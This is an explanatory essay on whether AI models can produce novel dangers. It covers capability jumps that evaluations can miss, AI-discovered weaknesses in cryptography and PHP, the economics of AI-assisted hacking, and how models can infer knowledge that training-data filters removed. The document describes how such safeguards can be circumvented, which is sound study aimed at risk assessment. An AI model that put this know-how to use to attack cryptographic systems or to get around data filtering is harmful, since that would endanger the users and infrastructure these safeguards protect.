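Steady progress in separate abilities could lead to a sudden jump in overall success. A project might need four abilities and fail if any one of them is missing. If a system gets three of them right 90% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time, it succeeds about 7% of the time. Improving the three strong abilities to 95% raises this only to about 9%. Improving the weak one to 90% instead raises it to about 66%. An assessor who watched only the overall score would see almost no change until the weak ability improved.

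The improvement needn't come from a new model either. A better harness can be enough, as it was on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If a user built a harness that similarly improved the model's scientific judgment after release, the company's earlier tests would no longer show what people could do with the model. Such a jump is possible but not certain, because real projects may not depend on four separate abilities so neatly, and a game is much easier to check than a scientific plan. Assessors could test for a potential jump by having a specialist supply the missing judgment and measuring how much the plan improves. If it improves a lot, fixing that one weakness would bring the model to the threshold, even though its current score is low.

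How much a missed jump would matter depends on who can use the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive ones. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 with expanded biology safeguards, although it had placed the model below the novel level. If Anthropic's classification were wrong, ordinary users would still face those safeguards, and its vetting of the organisations with access to Mythos would matter more.

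## Can AI create dangers that nobody has recorded?

In November 2026, Anthropic still judged that its newest model was below the threshold its policy sets for help with novel biological weapons. In computer security, AI had already found dangers that nobody had described.

A model limited to recall can only repeat recorded dangers, but a single unrecorded bug found by a model, even one of a familiar kind, is enough to show that this isn't true of all models. Inventing a new kind of attack would be a much larger step, and there is less evidence that models can do it.

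### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that seem hard to solve. RSA, for example, depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. People trust that these problems are hard mainly because experts have failed for decades to find a fast solution, so a machine that is good at mathematics could undermine that trust by finding one.

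In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so fixing a program won't remove them, and users will have to switch to different algorithms. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms or say whether they had found the same weaknesses, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

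The findings don't affect the new "post-quantum" standards from the US standards agency NIST, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to switch to the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed part of this two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms currently in use. Whitehouse wouldn't identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer, but he didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

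The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner, so this is not a fully independent confirmation. But "new" means more coming from the NCSC than from a university, because the NCSC belongs to Britain's signals intelligence agency, which would be more likely than most to know of an unpublished precedent. Governments and companies sometimes keep their own cryptanalysis secret. IBM knew of a powerful technique called differential cryptanalysis in 1974, about 15 years before academics published it.

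Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advising people to worry about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two widely used cryptographic systems. But *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet switch. The NSA would be unlikely to suggest that if it thought RSA of that size was already broken.

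The NSA's call for haste is compatible with the absence of an immediate threat, because adversaries already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca expresses the problem:

*secrets are at risk if x + y > z*

Here *x* is how many years the information must stay secret, *y* is how many years the switch will take, and *z* is how many years until an attack becomes practical. If medical records must stay private for 10 years and the switch takes 3, an attack that becomes practical in 8 years would expose some of them, even though nobody can read them today.

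If the weaknesses in the announcement really were unpublished, the models can't have recalled them. The announcement doesn't show whether the models recombined known methods or needed a new concept, and outsiders can't tell until the companies publish the methods.

### The separate result on the new standards

Many people confused these findings with another from the same week. On November 30, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the mixed messages left even security experts unsure how bad the news was.

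A panel of outside cryptographers assessed the attack in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer, and even against the smallest versions of the standards it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations (the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms).

The attack matters because the number of steps it takes grows more slowly than exponentially. For a lattice with a size parameter *n*, an ordinary exponential attack might take 2^n steps, while the new one takes roughly *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. If that multiple were 1, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would increase the exponential attack from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², but the new one only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. The real multiple is much larger, so the attack is useless at current sizes. The standards also gain security by adding components while keeping *n* at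 256.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical. It recommends continuing the switch, because quantum computers would threaten the old systems much sooner. The result is new but may never endanger anyone.

### A new attack from known tools

Anthropic had published details of earlier results in July, so outsiders could judge where the ideas came from. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which prove that a message or website is authentic. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, and nobody was using it yet.

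Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but they hadn't established whether anyone could find one. Claude Mythos Preview read the literature, ran experiments and found such a symmetry. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other discovered how to use it. The whole job took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices.

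For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break. Designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size, but that would remove most of the reasons for choosing HAWK.

The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly applies well-known tools more thoroughly than people had (*Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, 2026). He finds this particularly concerning because AI does such work well. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, similarly argues that AI's results up to August came from searching and recombining existing ideas, without any substantial new theory.

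Both assessments could be correct and HAWK would still be broken. A threat can therefore be new without depending on a new idea. A sceptic who expects models only to recombine known methods should still expect them to find new weaknesses, especially in systems that few people have studied.

The second July result, on AES, was much less threatening. AES is a cipher used almost everywhere, and it scrambles data in 10 or more rounds. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened 7-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion billion messages a second, that would take about 1.3 million years.

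### Old flaws in PHP

Most security flaws are mistakes in programs, not in mathematics. In October 2026, researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the flaws had existed for decades and let an intruder take over a vulnerable server without a password. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits a group called Calif with using GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of them, and the security company Wiz with independently discovering both.

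The flaws were partly on record. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes researchers turning a two-year-old bug that had stumped developers into working exploits in two weeks. Developers apparently knew that something was wrong but not how dangerous it was. The route from the fault to a takeover was not on record, and Wiz's researchers said that demonstrating the danger took an exceptionally complex chain of steps.

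Wiz also discovered the flaw independently. When two groups find a flaw within months of each other after everyone has missed it for decades, the tools have probably made it easier to find, and a third group may soon find it too. Keeping the details secret can then delay attacks only for a limited time, though in this case that seems to have been long enough to prepare a fix. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

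### Why most attacks were still familiar

The attacks people suffered that autumn were less original. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's November 24 finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September. The agency judged them faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

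This fits with the discoveries in PHP and cryptography, because attackers seldom need anything new. Suppose a criminal has $10,000 to spend, each attempted break-in costs $100, and 2% succeed. That pays for 100 attempts and about 2 break-ins. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to $5, the same money pays for 2,000 attempts and about 40 break-ins. Break-ins increase twentyfold without any new ideas. Someone who dismissed the risk because models "only know what's written down" would miss this increase.

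The NCSC's finding is also limited evidence of what AI could do. The agency can only classify attacks that somebody has detected, and a truly new method is more likely to escape notice. Many of the people using the best models to search for new flaws are also defenders, whose discoveries don't show up as attacks because they report them so that others can fix them.

The NCSC's warnings about the next few years also largely concern old problems. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and warns that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations exposed to AI that uncovers longstanding weaknesses. Those weaknesses may still be unrecorded, as the ones in PHP largely were.

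### Checking on a computer and in a laboratory

Running an attack on software or a cipher is often enough to show whether it works. Mythos Preview found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. To check it, researchers choose a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. A model can run the same check after every attempt.

A biological design needs a physical test, and the result may be ambiguous or may not hold in a living body. Suppose a search covers 10,000 candidates. If each check takes a minute on a computer and 100 can run at once, the search takes 100 minutes. If each takes a week in a laboratory that can handle 10 at a time, it takes 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years.

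This is a good reason not to treat the cryptographic findings as a sign that novel biological threats must be close. It may also explain why Anthropic's expert teams could produce plans quickly with Mythos 5.2 and still score poorly on feasibility.

However, some discoveries in cryptography are also slow to check. The model found the AES attack in a week, but the attack was impossible to run in full, so two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. In biology, programs that predict the results of experiments can reduce the number of physical tests needed, as they did for GPT-6's protein designs, and automated laboratories can run more tests. If prediction became accurate enough to replace most tests, biology would lose much of this protection.

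Defence also differs between the two fields. Developers can send a software fix around the world in a day, although many users will be slow to install it. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes years. Whitehouse estimated that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, but the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Developing a vaccine or a drug usually takes months at the very least. Novel biological threats are therefore probably harder to find than novel software flaws, but could do more damage before anyone had a remedy.

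### Leaving dangerous texts out

If a danger comes from recall, developers can reduce it by removing the relevant texts before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They used a list of terms to find documents that might contain information about biological threats, then a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

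The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about that subject, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards that developers add after training did. This durability matters most for models that anyone can download and modify.

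But the filtered models could still understand and use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine may find the text that its developer filtered out, so developers still need other safeguards.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried a finer method, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which removed as much medical ability with less damage to other abilities. For their largest models, filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because a filter that worked only on small models would be of little use. But their models were far smaller than the ones that found the weaknesses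 in cryptography, and probably too weak to work out much of what the filter had removed.

### Working out what is missing

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model can infer a fact not stated in its training data. In one experiment, they gave a city a meaningless code name and trained a model on statements of the city's distance from other, named cities. None gave the city's real name. The model could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it.

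The distances are enough to locate the city. One distance puts it somewhere on a circle around a known point. A second circle normally crosses the first in two places, and a third distance picks one of them. But the model learned the distances separately during training, and it combined them without having them in its prompt or writing out any reasoning.

The models showed the same ability in other tasks. One trained only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write a definition of it. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now very old and were unreliable, particularly when the hidden structure was complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so stronger models may well do better still.

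Filtering is difficult here because the clues can be harmless by themselves. Suppose a dangerous fact follows from five clues, each of which appears in ten innocent documents. A filter that removed half of those documents at random would still leave at least one copy of every clue about 99.5% of the time, and it would also remove a great deal of useful text.

In one respect, the experiment makes inference look easier than it would be in practice, because the researchers trained the model on many statements about the same hidden city. Real clues would be scattered among trillions of words with nothing to connect them. But the researchers also didn't let the models reason in writing or search for more clues, and current models routinely do both.

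A filter's protection therefore depends on the kind of fact it removes. Reasoning can't replace a missing measurement, so filtering should work best for experimental results that can't be inferred from the remaining data, and biology has many of these. It should work worst for answers that follow from general principles, because a developer would have to remove the principles too.

Cryptography is an extreme case of this. Nobody could have filtered the attack on HAWK out of the training data, because no text contained it. A developer could only have removed the published research and ordinary mathematics the attack was based on, and the model had access to the published research while it worked. A model without any of that knowledge would be useless for designing better cryptography and for most other tasks.

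After the December findings, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the results, tightened the security of their most capable models and strengthened safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These measures apply only to their own models. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do this research, so they want everyone else to replace the vulnerable algorithms too.
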